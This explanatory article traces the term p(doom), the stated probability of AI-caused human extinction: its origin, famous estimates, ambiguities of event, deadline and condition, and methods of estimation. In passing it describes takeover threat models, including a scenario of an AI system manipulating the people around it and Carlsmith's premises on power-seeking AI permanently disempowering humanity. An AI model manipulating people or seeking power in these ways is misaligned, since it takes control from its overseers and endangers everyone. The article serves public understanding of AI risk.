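# P(doom): the practice of stating a probability of AI-caused human extinction, and the criticisms of it

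## What p(doom) means and how the habit of stating it began

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's own estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. The term began as shorthand on internet forums where people argue about the dangers of AI. Since 2023, journalists and podcast hosts have asked AI researchers, heads of AI companies, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission and at least one professional live streamer for their p(doom). Answers have ranged from 0 to more than 99.9 per cent.

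Two of those answers came from one debate on *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, put his p(doom) above 90 per cent. His opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, put his below 0.1 per cent. The figures differ by a factor of more than 900. Each man was reporting how strongly he believed something, not a measurement.

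### The vocabulary

In probability theory, P(X) stands for the probability of X, a number between 0 (X cannot happen) and 1 (X is certain). For a fair die, P(six) is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. P(doom) uses the same notation, but the coming century will happen only once, so nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by counting outcomes over many trials, as they could with a die. The figure has to be a credence, also called a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number. A doctor who is 70 per cent sure that a patient has appendicitis is stating a credence, since this patient either has it or does not.

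*What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer for newcomers, uses betting odds to explain a p(doom) of 20 per cent, and points out that the figure does not mean doom occurred in a fifth of some set of past cases. A person with a credence of 20 per cent in an event would think it fair to stake £1 on it for a profit of £4. No one could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction, so here the bet is only an aid to thought. Equivalently, the speaker thinks doom is about as likely as drawing the red ball from an urn that holds one red ball and four white ones.

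These estimates often refer to two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so that one system could draft a contract, plan a bridge and teach a class about as well as the people who do those jobs. Superintelligence, the higher bar, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outperform the best human strategist roughly as chess programs now outperform grandmasters. Writers sometimes confuse the two. In June 2025 the technology trade site eWeek wrote that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, regards superintelligence as a precursor to AGI, which reverses the usual order.

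The distinction matters because many people give their number on the assumption that one or the other gets built. That makes it a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, written with a vertical bar that readers pronounce "given". The chance that a flight leaves late may be 20 per cent, and the chance that it leaves late given a snowstorm 90 per cent. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed several different quantities that people call p(doom), among them the chance of death soon after AGI, given AGI, and the same chance given superintelligence. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the figure in two, into "p(doom | agi)" and "p(agi)". The rule that joins the parts is

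P(doom) = P(doom | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(doom | no AGI) × P(no AGI).

Two people can have the same p(doom) but disagree about how likely AGI is. Suppose one gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and doom a 20 per cent chance if it does. The other gives AGI 90 per cent, and doom 11 per cent if it arrives. If both treat the chance of AI-caused doom without AGI as negligible, both have a p(doom) of about 10 per cent. If asked instead how likely doom is if AGI arrives, the first would answer 20 per cent and the second 11.

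"Doom" usually means existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, distinguishes this from a catastrophic event, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows for recovery. The Black Death killed a third of Europe but counts as catastrophic rather than existential, because Europe recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever remove would be existential even if everybody survived its founding. So would an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world from humans, if it left people permanently powerless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the broad definition into use in 2002, and a commenter under *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, blames him for blurring the difference between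 extinction and losing control of the future. A person could reasonably think one of these several times more likely than the other.

P(doom) means the probability that the catastrophe happens, and it should take into account whatever people are likely to do to prevent it. Because "doomed" ordinarily means that nothing can save you, someone new to the term might also take it for the probability that catastrophe is already unavoidable. Both the explainer and the commenter under *Taboo P(doom)* reject that reading.

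### Why anyone would put a number on it

The habit is associated with two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, which the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and try to improve how they reason under uncertainty. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Members of both communities who call something "likely" are often asked how likely they think it is.

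Their simplest reason is that words for probability hide disagreement. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of two speakers who both say "I'm optimistic", one meaning a risk below 1 per cent and the other a risk below 20 per cent. They would seem to agree, though the limits they have in mind differ twentyfold. Careful people also use ambiguous words for probability. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) is a published log of conversations between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful than he is. Explaining his hope in an email, Shah twice called a way of avoiding extinction "non-trivially probable". A reader could take that to mean 5 per cent or 40 per cent, and the case for optimism would be much stronger at 40.

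Stating a belief as a number also lets a person revise it by rule. Rationalists take their standard from Bayes' theorem, one form of which multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who puts doom at 10 per cent holds odds of 1 to 9. If that person then sees a result three times as probable in a world headed for doom as in a safe one, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent. This calculation does not work with a phrase such as "fairly worried". Few people who quote a p(doom) do such calculations, and the ratio of three is itself a judgement, but the ideal explains why it seems natural to them to express a belief as a number.

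For effective altruists, the figure also affects where money should go. In an online argument with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, Yudkowsky said he thought the chance of badly built AI wiping out humanity was easily above 10 per cent. He added that if someone could show it was under 1 per cent, AI would probably be the wrong place for the next dollar, because other neglected dangers such as nanotechnology would then deserve it more.

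The size of the number also mattered because a 10 per cent risk threatens people now alive, so the case for reducing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. Longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, had become known for arguments that multiplied a minute chance of extinction by an astronomical number of future people, and so justified almost any expense. According to the commenter who proposed splitting p(doom) in two, many people dismissed this reasoning as mathematical blackmail. The commenter also recalled, with some suspicion, that estimates tended to rise after the argument had fallen out of favour, but gave no figures and granted that researchers could have raised their estimates because AI systems had improved.

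### A sceptic's phrase

The earliest known use of the term comes from Tim Tyler, a programmer who thought estimates of doom were too high. On 25 May 2009 he commented on a gloomy LessWrong post about the state of the world, saying that humanity's position looked "pretty sweet" to him and asking why so many people thought otherwise. He wrote that the end of the world was perhaps the most repeated false prediction in history, and that the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock had kept its hands near midnight for half a century. When challenged, he replied, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." He suggested that the reason was attention-seeking, and noted that people paid attention when the astronomer Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

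In that comment, Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, not AI in particular. Another participant objected that if the world had ended, nobody would be around to notice, so survival so far proves little. Tyler answered that he was relying on how long the world had lasted, which is some evidence.

In 2010 Tyler used the phrase to criticise the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which raised money from donors to study how to build AI that would not destroy humanity. Tyler argued that such a body needs the world to be at risk before it can offer to save it, and that its staff would be people who already had a high "p(DOOM)", in his capitals. He concluded that anyone who wanted to know the real probability should ask someone else. LessWrong's readers voted the comment down to a score of minus 4. One defender replied that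 the institute's researchers could have earned five times as much elsewhere, and that anyone who sincerely believed in a danger would also try to raise money to counter it.

The reply is stronger against the charge about money, since fund-raising looks much the same whether the danger is real or imaginary. It is weaker against the point about who joins, because a group that recruits worried people will report a high average even if every member is honest. Tyler treated the probability as a real quantity that interested parties were getting wrong. He wrote that there were social explanations for predictions of doom "more-or-less independent of the actual value of p(DOOM)", and he wanted people to study those explanations to see what was left over.

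### Eleven years of numbers without the name

A LessWrong reader searched for uses of the term between Tyler's 2010 comment and late 2021 and found none.

In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before, answered questions about AI risk in a post on LessWrong and put the probability of disaster at roughly 5 to 50 per cent. That range is too wide to be much of a guide to the size of the risk, but it shows that a founder of a leading laboratory would not rule out even odds of disaster.

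The most widely repeated estimate of those years came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten, though he did not call this p(doom). The estimate appeared in a table with others for asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. AI was the largest single risk in the table, and Ord put the total risk at one in six. Rees had offered the general public a single number for the whole century, while Ord gave a separate number for AI, with a time limit and a definition of the event.

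The term itself appears again on 6 November 2021, in the log of a conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. The conversation was the last in a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tyler had aimed the term at people in this same organization, then called the Singularity Institute. MIRI's index dates the whole conversation to 6–14 November, and the log came out the following March.

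Shah had asked for a concrete story of how AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky gave one in which researchers scale up a game-playing system until it begins to manipulate the people around it. Shah replied that he could see how this led to existential catastrophe if the programmers ignored such an early warning sign, and added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". In rationalist usage, a crux is a belief that would change one's conclusion if it proved false, so Shah meant that his estimate might depend on how programmers would react. He did not explain the term p(doom), and Yudkowsky went straight on to argue about the programmers without asking about it.

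It is unclear whether Shah got the phrase from Tyler. A reader who searched for it first guessed that Shah had either coined it on the spot or picked it up in private conversation. The reader then learned that Tyler's claim to the term, going back to about 2009, was already on record, and wondered what had happened in between. Many later accounts name Tyler as the first user, which is safe enough as a statement about dates but doesn't establish whether Shah got the phrase from Tyler.

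People who coin a phrase in mid-argument usually explain it or put it in quotation marks. Shah did neither in the log, so the term was probably in spoken or private use among AI safety researchers before November 2021. It is harder to say where those researchers got it. They constantly write P( ) around things, and "doom" and "doomed" appear often elsewhere in the log, so any of them could have combined the two without having read an unpopular comment from 2010. Independent invention is the likelier explanation because it doesn't require an undiscovered link to that comment, but a single chat log from, say, 2015 would be enough to overturn it.

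### From in-joke to standard question

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Within a few months, discussion of p(doom) had spread beyond the forums. On 27 April Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, published a post called "My views on 'doom'", which gave separate probabilities for different outcomes. Six days later *The Independent* ran a headline announcing a 50 per cent chance that AI ends in doom. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google and began to warn of the danger in public. In July Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told Australia's ABC that he had arrived at about 20 per cent. Neither Hinton nor Bengio came from the rationalist community, and their standing made it much harder for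 outsiders to dismiss the number as an eccentricity of the forums.

The press also took up the term. That July, *Fast Company* told readers how to calculate their own score, and the ABC wrote in a headline that the phrase had started as "a dark in-joke". On 6 December 2023, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* devoted an article to it, "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". This introduced many readers to p(doom) as a statistic that technology executives had and could compare. Roose's article also included doubts, among them the suggestion that people who quote a p(doom) are mainly signalling that they belong among those who take AI risk seriously.

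In June 2025, eWeek explained the phrase to business readers and listed p(doom) figures for Elon Musk and for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The term has also spread to music and economics. The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records in 2024, and two economists, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, used the term in the title of a 2026 journal article. Yudkowsky, whom many people credit with popularizing the phrase, has objected to it, as the title of the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* indicates.

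Published lists of people's estimates then made the question routine. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a list of well-known people's estimates on its website, and the high numbers there support its case. Wikipedia's article on the term has a table of more than thirty people, ranging from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0 per cent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent or more. Between them are company founders, philosophers, journalists and the election forecaster Nate Silver.

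Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, has made "What's your P(doom)?" a regular segment and the show's slogan. He concedes that an answer may give only about one bit of information, namely whether the guest's estimate is between 10 and 90 per cent or the guest is confident one way or the other. He asks because more than a third of his guests either fall outside that range or dispute the question, and he wants to know which kind of guest he has before the argument begins. The Wikipedia table cites the show for its entries on Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum (12 per cent), the researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud (85 per cent each) and the streamer known as Destiny (5 per cent).

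Compilers of a p(doom) table have to fill every cell, so they have sometimes turned a remark into a number. Altman is listed at "greater than 0 per cent" because he called the risk big enough to take seriously. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the same entry because he said the risk was worth researching very carefully. The entry for Holden Karnofsky, formerly the head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reads "10–90%". Karnofsky wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover, in the scenario he was discussing, below 10 or above 90 per cent.

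## Which event, by when and on what conditions

Karnofsky's entry of 10 to 90 per cent is for AI takeover if AI able to transform the world arrives very soon. Other entries in the same table are for extinction by 2100, for a permanently ruined future, or for an outcome that a podcast guest did not specify. To interpret a p(doom), a reader needs to know the event, the deadline, and whether the speaker assumes that AGI or superintelligence arrives. The reader also needs to know whether the figure allows for efforts to prevent disaster and whether the speaker has adjusted it for other people's opinions. Few public statements include all of this information.

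### One set of beliefs, several answers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives this century. If it does, she gives a 30 per cent chance to an AI takeover and a separate 10 per cent chance to some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dictatorship run by people with AI's help. If AI systems take over, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she rules out AI disasters without superintelligence and extinction by any route other than takeover.

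Her probability of extinction this century is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. Her probability of takeover this century is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 per cent. If the question assumes superintelligence, the 60 per cent drops out, so takeover has a probability of 30 per cent and irreversible failure of any kind 30 + 10 = 40 per cent. She can truthfully give any of these four numbers as her p(doom), and two more follow from the same beliefs:

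| Event | This century | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 9% | 15% |
| AI takeover | 18% | 30% |
| Any irreversible failure | 24% | 40% |

A shorter deadline widens the range of her answers further. If she gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and expects any disaster to follow quickly, her ten-year figure for extinction is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 per cent. Her largest answer is then 13 times her smallest, though both come from the same beliefs.

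### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano published numbers like these in April 2023, after people misread figures he had quoted on a podcast. He separated dying from having a bad future, because he thought AI systems might well take over without killing everyone. He also separated being killed by AI from dying soon after it arrives, because AI could speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills people. Christiano would not call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting.

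By takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping humans. He put the probability at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.

He gave a 20 per cent probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that could make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as war or terrorism, for 9. His largest figure, 46 per cent, was for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within the same ten years. This combined the 22 per cent for takeover, the 9 per cent for mass death without takeover, and 15 per cent for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

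Paul Christiano gives a 22 per cent probability of AI takeover and a 20 per cent probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI being built. He gives only an 11 per cent probability to both happening, so in half of his takeover cases most people are still alive after ten years. One reader pointed out that some of those people might die later, so the share of takeovers that eventually kill most of humanity could be more than half.

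"Most humans" also falls short of extinction. Christiano said, when asked, that he meant more than half of humanity, yet a published list of estimates describes his 20 per cent as the probability of human extinction. Headlines were similarly imprecise. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted his podcast remark, which gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. *The Independent*'s headline that spring put the chance of doom at 50 per cent. Both are consistent with his breakdown, where the corresponding figures are 11 and 46 per cent, but anyone who saw only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that he had changed his mind.

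Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Only the 15 per cent estimate had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that.

Christiano's figures all assume that people do their best to prevent disaster, as he confirmed when a reader asked. Another reader put the risk at 95 per cent or more if AI governance proved ineffective. Christiano replied that if people made no effort to avoid takeover, he would raise his probability of a takeover by systems that humans build from 15 per cent to about 50, and to 80 or 90 if the neglect continued indefinitely. He doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world, because a company that makes its AI obey instructions in order to sell it is already making some effort.

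In the same reply, Christiano thought the gap between his 50 per cent and the reader's 95 reflected real disagreement, because he was much less sure than the reader that takeover would be a hard problem to solve. The reader then explained that the 95 per cent rested on a different condition, that people try various measures and these prove insufficient. That condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since only luck could then save anyone. Part of the gap may therefore have come from the difference in conditions.

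Comparing two people's p(doom) can also mislead about how much they differ on extinction. According to a commenter on the same post, Vitalik Buterin puts his p(doom) at 12 per cent and extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more, which is at least three quarters of the total. Christiano's share is at most 43 per cent (20/46), counting every case in which most people die as extinction. His p(doom) is nearly four times Buterin's, but his figure for mass death is only about twice Buterin's figure for extinction. The deadlines also differ, because Christiano's ten years start whenever powerful AI arrives.

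Christiano made another statement in September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board. As Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems act as their makers intend), "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". This prediction applies only if superintelligence arrives and alignment has not improved enough, whereas his 22 per cent included the chance that alignment would improve. He may have become gloomier, but the prediction is poor evidence of that, even though it sounds far gloomier than 22 per cent.

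### What public statements specify

The table below gives ten statements in order of date. "None" means that the speaker attached no deadline or condition to that statement.

| Speaker and date | Number | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next hundred years | None |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives (implied) |
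| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, reported April 2024 | "Less likely than an asteroid"; lists print under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, June 2024 | Over 50% (independent); 10–20% (all things considered) | The "existential threat" | None | None |
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI, August 2025 | At least 95% | Extinction | None | Current trends continue |
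| Dario Amodei, 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2025 book | "Everyone dies"; lists print over 95% | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Next decade | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 | About 50% | "We all die" | None | Someone creates superintelligence (added later) |
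| Nate Soares, October 2026 | Over 50% | Extinction | Next decade | None |

Amodei's event is the most loosely defined. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words could equally describe a lasting tyranny or a disaster from which people recover.

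His two figures also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a mediocre outcome. A commenter on Christiano's post instead gave 31 per cent to doom, 36 per cent to things turning out fine and 33 per cent to outcomes that fit none of his categories. A reader who subtracted the commenter's p(doom) from 100 would get 69 per cent, almost twice the probability he gave to things turning out fine.

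In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoided this problem by specifying, before he discussed probabilities, that "x-risk" meant the risk of extinction from AI. He then calculated that cutting this risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. That figure depends on his definition. If the event were takeover, and half of all takeovers left everyone alive, the same reduction would save about four million.

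Estimates differ in their deadlines as much as in the events they cover. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within one decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If the thirty-year risk were the same in every decade, it would be only about 3 to 7 per cent per decade, so the later remark implies either a higher risk or one concentrated in the coming years. The later remark is also weaker, because calling a figure reasonable does not commit Hinton to it, and he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

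Some people set no deadline. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI kills humanity at any point in the indefinite future. Irving's deadline, when he gives one, applies to the causes of extinction instead of the deaths. In *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, the Ukrainian news site Glavred quoted him as saying that the danger comes mostly from actions in the next few to ten years. On that wording, extinction in 2050 could count if it resulted from actions taken by 2036.

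The same estimate has been given both with and without a condition. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent, without stating a condition. Twelve days later, in a post on X, he gave the 50 per cent on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence. The two versions are nearly the same for a person who thinks superintelligence almost certain, but someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance would need to lower the unconditional figure to 30 per cent. Irving claims no precision for his number, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), but even a rough number can differ by a factor of two depending on whether it includes the condition.

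Soares's two estimates make different assumptions about what people will do. In August 2025 he put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, in a remark that *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) took from *The Times*. More than a year later, *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, in IBTimes UK, reported his estimate as above 50 per cent within the next decade. The first estimate assumed that governments do not intervene, and Soares wants them to halt the training of general-purpose AI. The second allows for a halt, and for superintelligence taking longer than ten years, so the lower figure need not mean that he had become more hopeful.

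The machine-learning professor David Krueger attaches a similar condition, telling Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Yudkowsky's condition is in the title of the book he wrote with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia described him as rejecting "a polite percentage", but published lists give his p(doom) as over 95 per cent and leave out the "if". Someone who was certain that the title is true, but gave governments a 40 per cent chance of preventing anyone from building superhuman AI, would have a p(doom) of 60 per cent.

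The lists that put LeCun's p(doom) below 0.01 per cent quote him as saying that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. In 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that he called any guess a wild one and p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Most people think nuclear war is far more likely than a fatal asteroid, so the second comparison would allow a number much larger than 0.01 per cent. He clearly thinks the risk is small, but neither remark gives a percentage.

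### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave two estimates for the same event in 2024. In a question-and-answer session with METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. He also gave an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, which took other people's views into account.

Hinton's higher number is an independent impression, which is what someone believes from the arguments alone. His lower one is an all-things-considered view, which also takes into account other people's opinions and the chance that he is wrong. The two can be far apart. If someone studies the arguments and arrives at 60 per cent, then learns that three equally well-informed colleagues say 5, 5 and 10 per cent, and gives all four opinions equal weight, her all-things-considered view is their average, 20 per cent. She may still find her own argument just as convincing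 but have less confidence in her ability to judge it. Hinton has not said that he averaged in this way, and he calls his estimate a gut feeling.

A person's p(doom) can change greatly depending on whether they allow for their own ignorance. One LessWrong critic of p(doom) wrote that he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, unless he assumes some mysterious breakthrough. In that sense, he wrote, his p(doom) is 100 per cent, but it falls a long way once he allows for his own ignorance.

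A person deciding what to do should normally use the all-things-considered view, because it draws on more information. Someone collecting opinions in order to average them would want independent impressions, since averaging all-things-considered views counts some people's opinions more than once. Writers choose between Hinton's numbers without explaining this difference. News reports mostly give 10 to 20 per cent. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes "more than 50 percent" in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, and *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, also cites the higher figure as a reason to take the arguments seriously. Hinton did give both numbers, but readers who see only the higher one won't learn that he settled on a much lower one after listening to his colleagues.

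### The ambiguity objection

Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that these differences are a reason to abandon the term. The versions of p(doom) can have wildly different probabilities and depend on different disputed facts, so two people who argue about p(doom) may be arguing about different questions without noticing. A forecast for the next few years may depend on whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can become AGI at all. The chance of death given AGI may depend on whether AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, and the chance given superintelligence may depend on how hard it is to align.

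A commenter on King's post gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity but are not much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and says 90 per cent. Bob counts only extinction and says 5 per cent, adding that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly infers from Bob's number that he thinks loss of control is unlikely. They agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

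The later LessWrong post, which calls p(doom) a "dumb meme", reports conversations with people who think AI might kill 99.999 per cent of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. They give a p(doom) of roughly zero because the species would survive. The writer has also met people who exclude a gradual loss of human influence because it would be too slow, and others who disagree about whether the number covers five years, ten years or the century. He doesn't mind vague statements in general, but he thinks "40 per cent" sounds exact, so listeners don't realise that they need to ask what it means.

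One reply is that speakers can define the term. One commenter on the post uses it to mean the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. The creator of the speech-generation site 15.ai, who goes by the name 15, defined it in a single sentence in September 2026. He put the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI below 1 per cent, arguing that humanity will always find ways to intervene. A forecaster who had debated a well-defined version of the question in a tournament found the debate frustrating, but said it had shown him that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century at all.

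This answers the objection for two people in conversation. It helps less with numbers in headlines or tables, which often omit the definition, as happened with Christiano's "most humans". The critics could fairly respond that p(doom) became popular because it is short, and that a speaker who adds the event, the deadline and the condition hardly needs the term. That is close to King's own advice to describe the exact class of events when talking to someone who understands probability.

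Other defenders point out that ordinary words are no clearer. "I'm worried about AI risk" leaves the same five things open as "my p(doom) is 50 per cent", and it also leaves out how worried the speaker is. One commenter observed that an AI safety researcher and a climate scientist might both call the risk in their field "high", even if only the researcher means that the listener and the listener's children will probably die. The "dumb meme" writer answered that at least nobody mistakes "worried" for a measurement. He is right, but a listener who knows that a p(doom) is imprecise still learns more from it than from "worried". Apart from her ten-year figure, the woman's answers in the worked example ranged from 9 to 40 per cent, and any of them would tell a listener that she thinks the danger is substantial.

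Liron Shapira's defence relies on this kind of coarse sorting. He concedes that if everyone put extinction between 10 and 90 per cent, debating whether 30 or 70 is better would be a waste of time. But many of his guests don't give an answer in that range. He estimates that the question yields about one bit of information, which is roughly right. A bit is what a listener learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of the guests fall outside the range or dispute the question, the answer provides 0.92 bits.

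He calls it a "high-order bit", meaning it settles the largest difference first, as the first digit of a price does. His best example is the debate between Tegmark and Ball, which he thought became much clearer once both had answered, because their disagreement about policy followed from their figures. Changing the definition moved the woman's answer by a factor of 13 at most, whereas Tegmark's and Ball's answers differed by a factor of 900. Differing definitions can occasionally produce a gap that large, as with the people who expect AI to spare a few thousand humans, but one follow-up question would reveal this.

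*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the number in much the same way, mainly to get to the question "why?" Its writer might ask employees of leading AI companies for their p(doom). He thinks anyone who answers below 1 per cent probably doesn't know the arguments, and if someone says 80 per cent, he can go straight to what people in their position should do. He admits that people mean different things by the term, that it is of little use between two people who already know the basics, and that it isn't particularly worth spreading.

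He would be wrong to sort people before asking that question. The creator of 15.ai answers below 1 per cent because he expects people to intervene, so his low figure doesn't show that he hasn't heard the arguments. The writer's figure is about 80 per cent, and he says most of the remaining 20 comes from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Both men count on human action to prevent disaster but differ over how likely it is to succeed. A listener can't tell from the two numbers alone whether they also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be if someone built it.

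## How people arrive at a number

Most people who give a p(doom) have read or heard the arguments and named the figure that felt right. ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023) calls it "your best guess". Others list the steps that would lead to disaster, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Many in both groups then move their number towards the numbers of people they trust.

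A gut feeling may rest on years of study, so it isn't worthless just because no calculation supports it. But unlike a list of steps, it gives two people who disagree nothing specific to argue about.

### Multiplying the steps

This method extends the calculation P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI) to more steps, each with a probability given that the earlier ones have happened.

Yoshua Bengio's figure of about 20 per cent came partly from a calculation of this kind. According to *P(Doom)*, a prediction-market question about the next figure he will give, his inputs in July 2023 included a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying these gives more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails.

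The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known chain of premises in 2021. He split the question of whether power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises: (1) people become able to build the relevant kind of advanced AI; (2) they have strong incentives to build and use it; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; (4) some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Because all six premises have to hold, Carlsmith multiplied their probabilities, which gave about 5 per cent.

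He later raised the total to about 10 per cent. Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find a published account of which steps had changed. Small increases in every step can double the total, since six steps of 61 per cent multiply to about 5 per cent and six steps of 68 per cent to about 10.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, put a modified version of Carlsmith's questions to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. He asked them to assume that AGI gets built, and he added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately orders an AGI to cause. These were the average answers:

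| Step, given the steps above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
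| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The answers to each step multiply to 18.7 per cent, while those of the self-described experts multiply to 29.6 per cent. The totals alone don't show that most of the difference comes from the fifth step, where the experts gave 75.9 per cent because they had much less faith in people's ability to contain a misbehaving AI.

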